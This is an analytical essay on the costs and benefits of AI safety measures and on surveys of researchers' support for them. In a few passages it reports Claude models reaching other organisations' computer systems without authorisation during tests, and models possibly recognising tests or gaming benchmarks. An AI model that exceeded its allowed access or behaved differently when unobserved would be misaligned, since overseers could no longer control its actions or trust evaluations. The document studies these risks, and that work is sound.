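Take an invented case. A developer is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of containing a serious defect. A test would catch the defect 80% of the time, and catching it would avert a loss of 100 (in millions of dollars, say). The test would also raise a false alarm for 5% of sound models, and each false alarm would cost 4 in needless delay. Running the test costs 0.5. On average, for each model tested:

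- catching defects saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6
- false alarms cost 0.98 × 0.05 × 4 ≈ 0.2
- the test itself costs 0.5

The net gain is about 0.9. If p is the probability of a defect, the gain is 80p − 0.2(1 − p) − 0.5, which is zero when p is about 0.9%. Below that probability, the developer does better to skip the test. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Net gain | Break-even probability |
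|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.9% |
| Chance of a defect is 1% | 0.10 | 0.9% |
| Chance of a defect is 0.5% | −0.30 | 0.9% |
| Test catches 40% of defects | 0.10 | 1.7% |
| Test catches 20% of defects | −0.30 | 3.5% |
| False-alarm rate is 30% | −0.08 | 2.1% |
| False alarm costs 20 | 0.12 | 1.9% |
| Test costs 2 | −0.60 | 2.7% |
| Loss averted is 20 | −0.38 | 4.3% |
| Loss averted is 1,000 | 15.30 | 0.09% |

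If the test catches only a fifth of defects and nothing else in the example changes, it isn't worth running at a probability of 2%. If instead the loss is ten times larger, the test pays for itself at a probability of less than one in a thousand.

A defect can justify strong safety measures even if it doesn't threaten extinction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million could easily put the chance of a similar incident at 2%, and want developers to look for such defects.

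The developer may not find the test worthwhile, because it pays for the test and the delay while other people suffer much of the loss. If the developer would bear less than about 44% of the loss in the example, it would lose more by testing than it would save, though society as a whole would still gain. A researcher who thinks defects unlikely could therefore support a legal duty to test and expect companies to resist it.

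#### Why a doubter would want the test

A test result is only useful if it could change what somebody does. If 2% of models are unsound, a developer without a test should release the model, accepting an expected loss of 2. Holding back every model for checks and repairs would be worse, with an expected loss of 3.9, because 98% of models are sound and each needless delay is a loss of 4. With the test, the expected loss falls to 1.1, including the loss from testing itself.

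An alarm raises the chance of a defect from 2% to about 25%. Three alarms in four are still false, but a 25% chance of losing 100 is much worse than a 75% chance of losing 4, so the developer should hold the model back. A pass lowers the chance of a defect to about 0.4%. The developer initially expects to release the model, but pays for the test because it might show that releasing it would be a mistake.

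If holding a model back always prevents the loss, the test is most valuable to someone who puts the chance of a defect at just under 4%, because releasing the model and holding it back then look about equally good. Someone who puts the chance above about 14% should hold the model back without paying for the test. Support for testing therefore doesn't necessarily rise steadily with worry, because the most worried people may prefer not to release the model at all.

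### What is a 1% chance of extinction worth?

The economist Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to extinction in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the roughly $10 million that US government agencies are willing to spend to prevent one death. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He admits that the comparison is limited and that nobody can be confident 4% was the right amount.

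Spending on safety might remove only part of the risk, however. In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety for a period of several years, after which humanity either goes extinct or survives. The best split is the one where an extra dollar of safety does exactly as much expected good as an extra dollar of consumption. This gives the formula

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

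where s is the share of income that goes to safety. "Effectiveness" is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the person should spend a little under 2% of their income on safety.

His full model uses these assumptions:

- without any spending on safety, there is a one-time 1% risk of extinction in ten years
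- spending can remove at most half of that risk
- spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part
- future generations count for nothing

Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, or about $13,400 per American per year. That would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The answer depends heavily on the initial risk:

| Risk without any spending | Best share of GDP | Risk that remains |
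|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.10% |

Solving Jones's equation for zero safety spending gives a risk of about 0.24%. Below that, even the first dollar does less good than it would if people spent it on themselves. By this equation, an ESPAI respondent who answered 1% should want a huge safety programme, while one who answered 0.1% should want none, even though both estimates are low.

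The effectiveness of safety spending matters as much as the probability of catastrophe. If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the best amount to spend would be zero even at a 1% risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, typically because the risk was low and safety spending did little to reduce it.

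#### Applying this to survey answers

Jones's 1% is a risk over about a decade, whereas ESPAI's plain extinction question has no time limit. A researcher who spreads a 1% chance evenly over the next century is giving each decade only about 0.1%, and on Jones's figures that justifies no spending now. A 5% chance spread over a century is about 0.5% per decade, which justifies spending 8.3% of GDP. (This is rough, since the model has only one period of danger.)

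A second difference has the opposite effect. Jones's figure is the risk if nobody spends anything on safety, but some of the researchers Gates interviewed were counting on safety work being done. If someone's 1% estimate would rise to 3% without that work, the model should use 3%.

The model's least reliable inputs are those for effectiveness, because nobody has measured how much of the risk money can remove. It's also hard to imagine AI safety making good use of a sixth of the economy. The model better supports a weaker conclusion, that a risk of 0.5% or 1% within a decade is easily large enough to justify serious spending if there are effective ways to spend the money.

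Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Even if the risk of extinction is about 1%, a figure they associate with the sceptical AI researcher Yann LeCun, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. But they assume that the payment removes the risk completely, so real safety research, which would only reduce the risk, would be worth less.

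They also find that society shouldn't develop transformative AI at all if it carries an immediate, one-off extinction risk above 0.28%. In an earlier paper, Jones found that much larger risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer. Whether a 1% risk justifies stopping AI therefore depends heavily on how much good someone expects AI to do.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which requires no unusual moral views, already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, implies that governments should reduce the risk even if people alive now must make extreme sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on longtermism.

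### Low risk, poor evidence

Researchers can think a risk is low and still think the evidence for this is poor. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report that rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend) as low for its models as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

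Someone with a low estimate can have good reason to want better testing. If the risk is low because today's models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the estimate could be out of date as soon as a more capable model arrives. Better tests would help the developer notice when the estimate no longer holds.

The review was fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Their agreement also covers only the models that existed in July, so it doesn't show whether they would give a low estimate for AI in general.

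METR's evaluators had far more access for a second review, which covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its claim that this kind of risk was "very low".

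Ratings can also change quickly. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" between its first two reports, the second of which covered only six months.

### Which measures suit a sceptic?

People who think catastrophe unlikely may also prefer different measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread gradually, like earlier technologies, and that people will stay in control of it. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative danger they discuss. They still want governments to do a lot about AI risk, but their priority is "resilience", which means preparing now so that society can limit the damage when something goes wrong.

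Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience measures into four groups:

- strengthening society in general, for example by protecting the free press
- building the capacity to respond, for example by funding research on AI risks, requiring transparency from developers of high-stakes systems and bringing more technical experts into government
- defences that help however AI turns out, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers
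- measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, such as encouraging competition and the open release of models

They describe the first three groups as "no regret" policies and hope that people with very different views of AI can agree on them. They also recommend the fourth group, but cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course.

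"AI as Normal Technology" opposes most "nonproliferation", meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as requiring a licence to build it or banning models that anyone can download. It argues that such limits are hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling. It also argues that the limits could do harm. If they leave thousands of products relying on the same few models, a flaw in one model could affect many products at once, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Windows. And if only a few companies can build advanced models, only their employees have the access that some safety research needs.

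Narayanan and Kapoor restate the case in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and they warn that governments that neglect resilience may have to impose harsher and less effective restrictions.

By this reasoning, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could want more money for safety research but oppose licences for developers. Narayanan and Kapoor add that licensing restricts people's freedom in a way that research funding doesn't, so the state needs a justification for it that reasonable people can't reject. Someone who puts the chance at 30% might think the danger itself is such a justification.

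Their position on pre-deployment testing is less clear. They doubt that anyone can work out AI's risks well before release, which makes testing at that stage less useful. But they treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers should look for before and after release.

Some researchers who think catastrophe unlikely argue that an AI system would have to prove itself reliable in less important work before anyone gave it access to anything consequential. This argument looks weaker after the incidents at Anthropic, in which a configuration mistake gave Claude access to other organisations' computers without anyone deciding to. This doesn't show that catastrophe is likely, but it gives even a sceptic a reason to want checks on how companies test their models.

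### Are small probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool for AI catastrophes, because nobody knows the probabilities. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the chance of a flush. AI catastrophes have no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

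Sometimes a rough estimate is enough. In the testing example, the developer only has to decide whether the chance of a defect is above 0.9%, and can look at how often earlier models had serious defects. The risk of extinction is harder to estimate. People's answers can change by a factor of hundreds of thousands when a survey changes its examples and answer format, while Jones's recommended spending falls from 15.8% of GDP to nothing as the risk falls from 1% to 0.24%.

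But a researcher can be unsure of a probability without thinking it negligible. Suppose a researcher finds two estimates of the chance of extinction in the next decade equally believable, 1% and one in a million. The average is about 0.5%, and the recommended spending in Jones's model is 8.3% of GDP. To justify spending nothing, the researcher would have to be fairly confident in the lower number. A critic can rightly reply that "equally believable" is another made-up probability, but deciding to do nothing also relies on a guess.

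Narayanan and Kapoor recommend trying to reduce the uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the question. They think the risk of catastrophic misalignment may likewise turn out to be zero, and that research could help show whether it is. This is a good argument for safety research that doesn't require believing the danger is real.

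A more troubling problem is that a large enough loss can make any probability seem important. If the loss in the testing example were a billion instead of 100, the test would be worth running at a probability of about one in a billion. Anyone could then demand a test by describing a bad enough disaster. Jones avoids this by counting only people alive today, which limits the loss. But his argument then gives no reason for strong safety measures to a researcher who really puts the chance at one in a million.

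### Better uses of money and attention

A measure can be worth more than it costs and still be a poor use of money. The test in the example costs 0.5 to run. If the same staff could have produced benefits of 1.5 by fixing known security holes, testing would leave the developer slightly worse off. Similarly, Jones's model compares spending on AI safety with consumption but not with other ways of saving lives. If a vaccination programme could save lives for much less than $10 million each, it should get the money first.

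*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out a related argument with two premises. The first is that AI can pose an existential risk only because of human frailty (roughly, people's own failings in building and using it). The second is that society already has other reasons to reduce those failings, and that doing so would also reduce the existential risk. The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on scenarios such as an AI takeover. The paper describes the step from the premises to this conclusion as open to debate, and it does look like the weak point. Better ethics training and ordinary regulation might reduce the risk a little without revealing whether a model behaves differently when its input suggests that nobody is monitoring it. Finding that out probably takes research designed for the purpose.

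Time that politicians spend on extinction could also come at the expense of work on other harms. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press are far more important than the catastrophic risks. Many AI researchers, too, worry more about harms like these.

The conflict between reducing catastrophic risk and reducing other risks from AI is more serious for some measures than for others. An outside auditor can check a model for both bias and dangerous abilities in the same visit, so there may be little conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor say that compromise works well for research funding, because governments can pay for research on both kinds of risk. Licensing might help contain a superintelligent AI, but it would also give a few companies more power, so someone who thinks extinction unlikely and corporate power dangerous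 has a good reason to oppose it.

Concern about AI can also draw attention to problems that governments have neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome better pandemic prevention prompted by fear of AI-assisted bioterrorism. They object to treating bioterrorism mainly as an AI problem, because restrictions on dangerous materials work whether or not an attacker used a chatbot.

### What if the test is wrong?

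A bad test can be worse than none if people stop monitoring the models that pass, because the defects it misses may then do more damage than they would have done without a test. In the example, the test misses a defect in 0.4% of models. Once the loss from each missed defect rises from 100 to about 326, the test does more harm than good overall.

This is a realistic worry. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on the benchmarks. She worries that plans for outsiders to verify and audit companies' safety claims are premature because the science is so young. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a similar limitation,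 which is that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the blog post on Anthropic's report, one of the company's filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before the company discovered it. When Anthropic first searched for unauthorised access by Claude, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a fourth because it had left out some transcripts from tests with internet access. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

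The best reply is to state how much a pass lowers the chance of a defect. In the example, a pass lowers it from 2% to 0.4%, which is useful but doesn't justify switching off other protections. If the detection rate is unknown, the developer should run the calculation with a pessimistic figure. With a detection rate of 20% instead of 80%, a pass lowers the chance only to about 1.7%, and the test isn't worth its cost.

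### Good at any probability, but not good enough

A robust policy is one worth adopting over a wide range of probabilities of catastrophe. Robust policies are attractive when experts disagree, because nobody has to settle the disagreement first. But a policy that helps a little in every possible future may still have drawbacks that outweigh the benefit in all of them.

Suppose a scheme for reporting AI incidents brings everyday benefits of 1, and would also prevent 5% of a catastrophic loss of 100. Its total benefit is 1 if the chance of catastrophe is zero and 1.5 if the chance is 10%, so the probability makes only a modest difference. The cost and effectiveness matter much more:

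| Version of the scheme | Net gain at 0% | Net gain at 1% | Net gain at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as hoped, costs 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Works as hoped, costs 2 | −1.00 | −0.95 | −0.50 |
| Delivers a quarter of the benefits, costs 0.8 | −0.55 | −0.54 | −0.43 |

Of the three versions, only the first is worth adopting, whether someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 0% or 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" policies could fall into any of these rows, because their essay explains why the policies would help but doesn't estimate how much they would help or cost. An early warning system that misses most dangers, or raises so many alarms that officials ignore it, would waste money however likely catastrophe is, even though the idea of such systems sounds sensible to almost everyone.

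## Does the support survive when a question names a cost?

Some of the support survives. In 2019, 59% of machine learning researchers agreed that institutions should review risky work before publishing it, even after being reminded that this would take up researchers' time. Support is much lower for more demanding measures, such as slowing AI down or halting some research. No survey appears to have asked researchers about the same measure with and without mentioning its drawbacks, so nobody knows how much mentioning them reduces support. Some drop would be normal, because people can sincerely want a safety measure and still think it requires too much sacrifice.

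### Why "more" is an easy answer

In their priority question, Grace and colleagues asked about "society", so a respondent can tick "much more" without deciding whether the money should come from hospitals, other computer science or her own grant. She may even have a self-interested reason to tick it, since AI researchers would receive much of any extra money.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, is one reason survey answers can differ from what people believe or would do. In an American experiment from the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some people whether individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 60% agreed. They asked others whether social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and about 57% agreed. Those figures add up to 117%, so about one person in six would apparently have agreed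 with both statements. Acquiescence matters little for ESPAI's question, but it could have raised the 59% in the 2019 survey, which gave respondents a statement to agree with.

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. About 40% of Americans used to tell pollsters that they had been to church in the past week. In 1993, Kirk Hadaway, Penny Long Marler and Mark Chaves compared such claims with counts of people in church and concluded that true attendance was about half the reported rate.

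ESPAI's respondents had less reason to pretend, because they answered online, without an interviewer, and the organisers promised to anonymise the results. Many were also willing to sound dismissive. Of 671 respondents, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI are due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. If 70% of the 671 wanted more safety research, as in the survey overall, at least 25% held both views. Those people were not just trying to look worried, although complaining that the public misunderstands AI may be popular among AI researchers.

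Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies that had measured both. In the median comparison, the hypothetical amount was 35% higher than the real one. ESPAI's question is even further from a real payment because it doesn't mention any payment. If it named a price, researchers would probably still overstate what they would give up, but by less.

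No study appears to have measured these biases in AI researchers' answers about safety, so how much they matter here is a guess.

### Important, but no more valuable than other problems

ESPAI's questions about Stuart Russell's argument ask for a comparison, if not quite for a sacrifice. After reading his warning about capable systems with badly set goals, respondents judged how important the problem is, how valuable it is to work on it today and how hard it is. AI Impacts gives the 2023 answers, which fall into three bands:

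| Question | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an important problem? | 14% (not real or not important) | 32% (moderately important) | 54% (very important or among the most important) |
| How valuable is work on it today, compared with other AI problems? | 30% (less) | 39% (as valuable) | 31% (more) |
| How hard is it, compared with other AI problems? | 13% (easier) | 30% (as hard) | 57% (harder) |

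Although 54% of respondents called the problem at least very important, only 31% thought that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. So at least 23% of respondents, more than two in five of those who rated it that highly, did not think work on it should come ahead of other work.

The contrast is even bigger with the question about society, where 70% wanted safety research to have more priority. If the people who answered the two questions were alike, at least 39% of researchers wanted more safety research but did not consider work on Russell's problem more valuable than other AI research. It may be impossible to tell from the individual answers who they are, because the organisers may have asked each person only one of the two questions. The questions received 1,321 and 1,329 answers, which add up to 2,650, the number of people who finished the survey.

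Respondents could have had good reasons for both answers, even though they seem to support safety research only when it requires no sacrifice. Russell's problem is only one part of safety research, and someone who wants more work on interpretability or formal verification might not care much about it. Most respondents also thought the problem was harder than other problems, so they may have expected an extra year of work on it to achieve little. A commenter on the blog thezvi suggested that researchers may think the problem can't be solved yet, or at all. Others may have expected the work to become more useful later, once the relevant systems exist.

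The source of the money also matters. If work on Russell's problem is exactly as valuable as other AI research, moving people from one to the other gains nothing. Society could still benefit from spending more on both and less on something else, and ESPAI's question about priorities allows for that.

Support on this question has grown quickly. According to AI Impacts, a third of researchers in 2016 thought the problem at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field, and 70% did in 2023. The share who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose less over the same period, from 49% to 70%. If researchers had only learned to say the right thing about safety, support should have grown more on the priority question, where "more" is an easier answer because there is no comparison.

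### Faster, slower or the same?

In 2023, ESPAI's organisers also asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents feel most optimistic for humanity's future. Of the 675 who answered, 35% chose slower progress, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress. Most of those who preferred slower progress chose "somewhat slower" (30% of all respondents). Only 5% chose "much slower", compared with 16% who chose "much faster".

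The organisers told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes the common objection that slowing down would make a careful developer fall behind a careless one. Even so, about two-thirds did not choose slower progress.

If these respondents were similar to the rest of the sample, at least 35% of researchers wanted more safety research but not slower AI. That is half of everyone who wanted more safety research. At least 8% wanted both more safety research and faster AI.

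A researcher can consistently hold both views. Slower progress could delay new medicines and other benefits, and a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may expect the delay to do more harm than good. She may also think safety research is what would make fast progress acceptable. Because the question was about feelings, some respondents may have been most optimistic about slower progress and still opposed any law to bring it about.

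Researchers may have become more willing to accept delay. In the newer survey, which Sandle reported in 2026, more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys had different respondents and different questions, so comparing them can't show how many researchers changed their minds.

### Safety before AGI, but no halt

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked its community to choose between two goals. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and 23% chose AGI. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people responded; 67% were mainly affiliated with academia, and 19% worked in corporate research. The survey was part of a study of the future of AI research by a panel that included both Russell and Thomas Dietterich, the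 critic who declined to take part in ESPAI.

Acquiescence can't explain this result, because choosing one goal meant rejecting the other. But the wording favoured the first option, since few people would want systems with an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits. Giving up the other goal may also have seemed a small sacrifice to respondents who didn't expect to reach it. In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the same choice might be harder today.

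Respondents also faced a tougher question about whether researchers should halt work aimed at AGI until there are ways to keep such systems fully safe and under control, and 70% opposed a halt. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits first and also opposed a halt. That is at least three-fifths of the 77% who put that balance first.

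The halt would have been an extreme measure, since nobody knows how long making AGI "fully" safe would take, or whether it is possible. A researcher could reject the halt and still accept a six-month delay. Together, the two answers suggest that most of these respondents wanted safety to guide AI research without stopping it.

The survey is too small and selective to be a good guide to the views of AI researchers in general. AAAI let the 475 respondents choose which topics to answer questions about, and only a little over 55% chose reasoning. If a similar share chose AGI, the AGI results come from about 260 people, who probably had a particular interest in the subject. More than half of all respondents were in North America.

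### An hour of a researcher's time

Zhang and colleagues came closest to naming a price. In September and October 2019, they asked researchers about "pre-publication review", a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing any work that might do harm. The discussion would have to:

- include the lead and senior authors
- last at least an hour
- be able to affect real decisions, such as whether to leave part of the research unpublished

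Respondents then said whether, given costs such as researchers' time, machine learning institutions should practise this kind of review. The table compares their answers with the same survey's results on the priority of safety research.

| Answer | More priority for safety research | Pre-publication review |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 68% | 59% |
| About the same as now | 24% | (not an option) |
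| Against | 5% | 33% |
| Don't know | 3% | 6% |

Support for review, where the question named a drawback, was only nine points lower than support for giving safety research more priority, but opposition was more than six times higher. Much of that opposition may come from the lack of a middle option in the review question. On the first question, 29% wanted safety research to have the same priority or less, close to the 33% who opposed review.

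Many of the supporters had low estimates. The survey's median estimate was 2%, and even if everyone above that supported review, at least 18% of the people at or below it did too. The true share is probably much higher, since there is no sign that everyone above 2% was in favour.

People who wanted safety research to have more priority were also more likely to support review. The link was statistically significant but weak, accounting for only about 3% of the variation in support among the 257 people who answered both questions. Wanting more safety research is therefore a poor predictor of whether a researcher would support review. The rough answer scales may have made the link look weaker than it is.

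The burden described in the question was also fairly small. An hour's discussion is short compared with the months that go into a paper, though the risk of having to leave out results is more serious. Respondents may not have expected even this burden to fall on them, because the review would apply only to work with "some chance of adverse impacts" and they may have thought their own papers harmless.

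The respondents who supported review may have wanted to prevent fake news rather than extinction. Earlier in 2019, OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared malicious use.

Zhang and colleagues also asked about another sacrifice, keeping research private. Most respondents accepted some secrecy. Only 22% said that researchers must always share the trained model, while 84% said they must always share a high-level description of the methods. But respondents who wanted more priority for safety were no more willing than others to keep research private. This is only weak evidence that they were unwilling to make sacrifices, because openness can also help safety by letting outsiders find a model's flaws.

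### Worried people turn down safety work too

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The lowest estimate was 5%, so nobody in the group had a low one.

The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into particular dangers, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to 2 ("much more"). The average was −0.14 for misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves seize control, and 0.78 for takeovers by people who use AI to seize power, where 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources. With so few respondents, −0.14 is too close to zero to show a real preference for cuts, though even a neutral result is striking from a group this worried.

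Respondents could also choose up to three of 14 fields as most needing significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, putting it tenth. If everyone had picked three fields at random, about 21% would have chosen each one. Advocacy and policy were among the most popular choices.

These people clearly thought AI could do harm. The most likely explanation is that they were comparing the next dollar or employee in each area, and thought that misaligned takeover already received a large share of the effort. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned towards fewer.

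The question left unclear whether the total budget was fixed. Respondents who thought it was had to vote for cuts somewhere, while those who expected it to grow could vote for more of everything. The organisers had also invited people already concerned about existential risk, and some had read memos arguing for more work on takeovers by people. The results therefore can't show what AI researchers in general would say, but they show that someone can decline to put more resources into preventing a catastrophe without thinking it unlikely.

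### When is "no" a sound answer?

People who reject a measure because of its downsides may still have wanted it. By the break-even calculation, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can support a week of testing, oppose a ten-year halt, and still have been sincere when she asked for more safety research.

The surveys fit this explanation, as far as anyone can compare them. In them, 59% supported an hour's discussion, 35% favoured slower progress, and at most 30% favoured halting AGI research. Support was lower for measures that required more sacrifice, but it did not disappear as soon as some sacrifice was required. However, these figures come from three surveys spread over about five years, and the measures differ in much more than the sacrifice they require. For example, researchers may have disliked the halt because they thought it unenforceable.

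Most researchers also don't seem to regard safety work as a burden. Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that it often slows important progress and wastes time. Someone who sees little downside to safety work has no reason to stop supporting it when a survey question mentions a small one.

Support that persists when a question names a drawback isn't necessarily well reasoned. A researcher might accept pre-publication review because she expects others to accept it or because her colleagues approve of it.

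If people are reasoning soundly, their refusals should depend on how likely they think catastrophe is and how well the measure works, not just on whether it costs anything.

That limits what ESPAI's missing cross-tabulation could show. If more safety research doesn't require giving anything up, even a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million has a reason to want it, because it would still bring a tiny benefit. Similar support at every estimate above zero is therefore consistent with both sound reasoning and easy agreement. The two can be clearly distinguished only when more safety research means giving something up.

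### An experiment to separate the two

A future survey could test those predictions by showing everyone the same proposal to expand safety research but randomly varying the stated cost. Some respondents would read about no cost. Others would read that the expansion would take 1%, 10% or 30% of the rest of the public budget for AI research. The survey would also ask everyone to estimate the chance of extinction, in a format that allows very small numbers, such as "1 in X".

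The results might look like one of these two patterns. All the figures are invented, and show the percentage of people who support the proposal:

| Share of AI research budget | Sound reasoning, estimate of 1–5% | Sound reasoning, estimate below 0.1% | Cheap agreement, estimate of 1–5% | Cheap agreement, estimate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost named | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1% | 68% | 45% | 40% | 40% |
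| 10% | 55% | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 25% | 5% | 20% | 20% |

Support falls in every column, so a fall alone doesn't show why people agreed. It is more useful to compare people with different estimates of the risk. If they are weighing costs and benefits, a gap in support should open between them once the proposal has a price. In this example, the gap reaches 40 points when the price is 10% of the budget. If they were agreeing because the proposal was free, support should fall by similar amounts in both groups, with the biggest drop at the first price.

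A survey the size of ESPAI's 2023 round could detect a gap that large. About 1,170 of its 2,778 respondents would have low estimates, or roughly 290 for each version of the proposal. If half of those 1,170 gave estimates below 0.1%, the difference between the two groups' drops in support would have a margin of error of about 16 points. Detecting a smaller gap would require more respondents or asking each person about several proposals.

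The experiment should also vary the proposal's stated benefit. Some respondents would read that it could cut the risk of extinction by half, and others that it could cut it by a twentieth. People who reason well should accept a higher cost for the larger reduction. A third version could describe a proposal that would reduce AI-assisted fraud but not the risk of extinction. People who worry mainly about everyday harms should still support that proposal when the question names a cost.

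It would also be useful to vary whose research loses money. A respondent who supports taking 10% from other people's research but refuses when the money would come from her own field may be sincere about the danger and still be protecting her job. That would differ from support given only because it required no sacrifice, and questions that mention only "society" can't reveal the difference.

Even these answers would be hypothetical, but the organisers could add a small real payment. In 2023, ESPAI respondents could take their $50 as a gift card or prepaid card, or give it to one of 15 charities. In a future round, the organisers could let respondents give any part of the money to a safety research group, then compare donations from people with different estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Fifty dollars is not much to many AI researchers, and some would keep it because they prefer other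 charities or think the group has enough money. But they would be choosing with real money, and if the choice were anonymous, they would have little reason to give for show.

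## Do researchers act on what they endorse?

Researchers only partly act on what they endorse. Safety is a small but fast-growing subject at the leading AI conferences, and when conferences require authors to discuss the harms of their own work, many do the minimum. Well-known sceptics fought a 2024 California bill that would have made safety testing compulsory, though they objected mainly to its liability rules and its focus on models. One of them later helped shape a milder law.

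### How much AI research is about safety?

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the most recent count, used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. Of the 55,794 papers, 2,328 were about the safety of the most capable AI systems. Their share grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS.

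*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used the same method on 69,290 papers from ten conferences, three of them devoted to AI ethics. It classified work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety, and work on discrimination and privacy as ethics.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group that tracks scientific publishing, uses a much broader definition. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* mentions topics including gender bias and algorithmic fairness. Its update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, covers about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023.

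| Count | Research covered | Earlier share | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Three leading conferences | 0.3% (2019) | 8.3% (2026, part of the year) |
| Silva | Ten conferences | 0.5% (2020) | 6.4% (2025) |
| ETO | AI articles of all kinds with English titles and abstracts | 2% (2017–2022) | 2% (2018–2023) |

The two conference counts are similar, but both teams used DeepSeek models to sort the papers, so they may share some mistakes. ETO's share is lower despite its broad definition, probably because it covers all AI research, not just the leading conferences, and stops in 2023. The number of safety articles in ETO's count quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, but the rest of AI research was growing quickly too.

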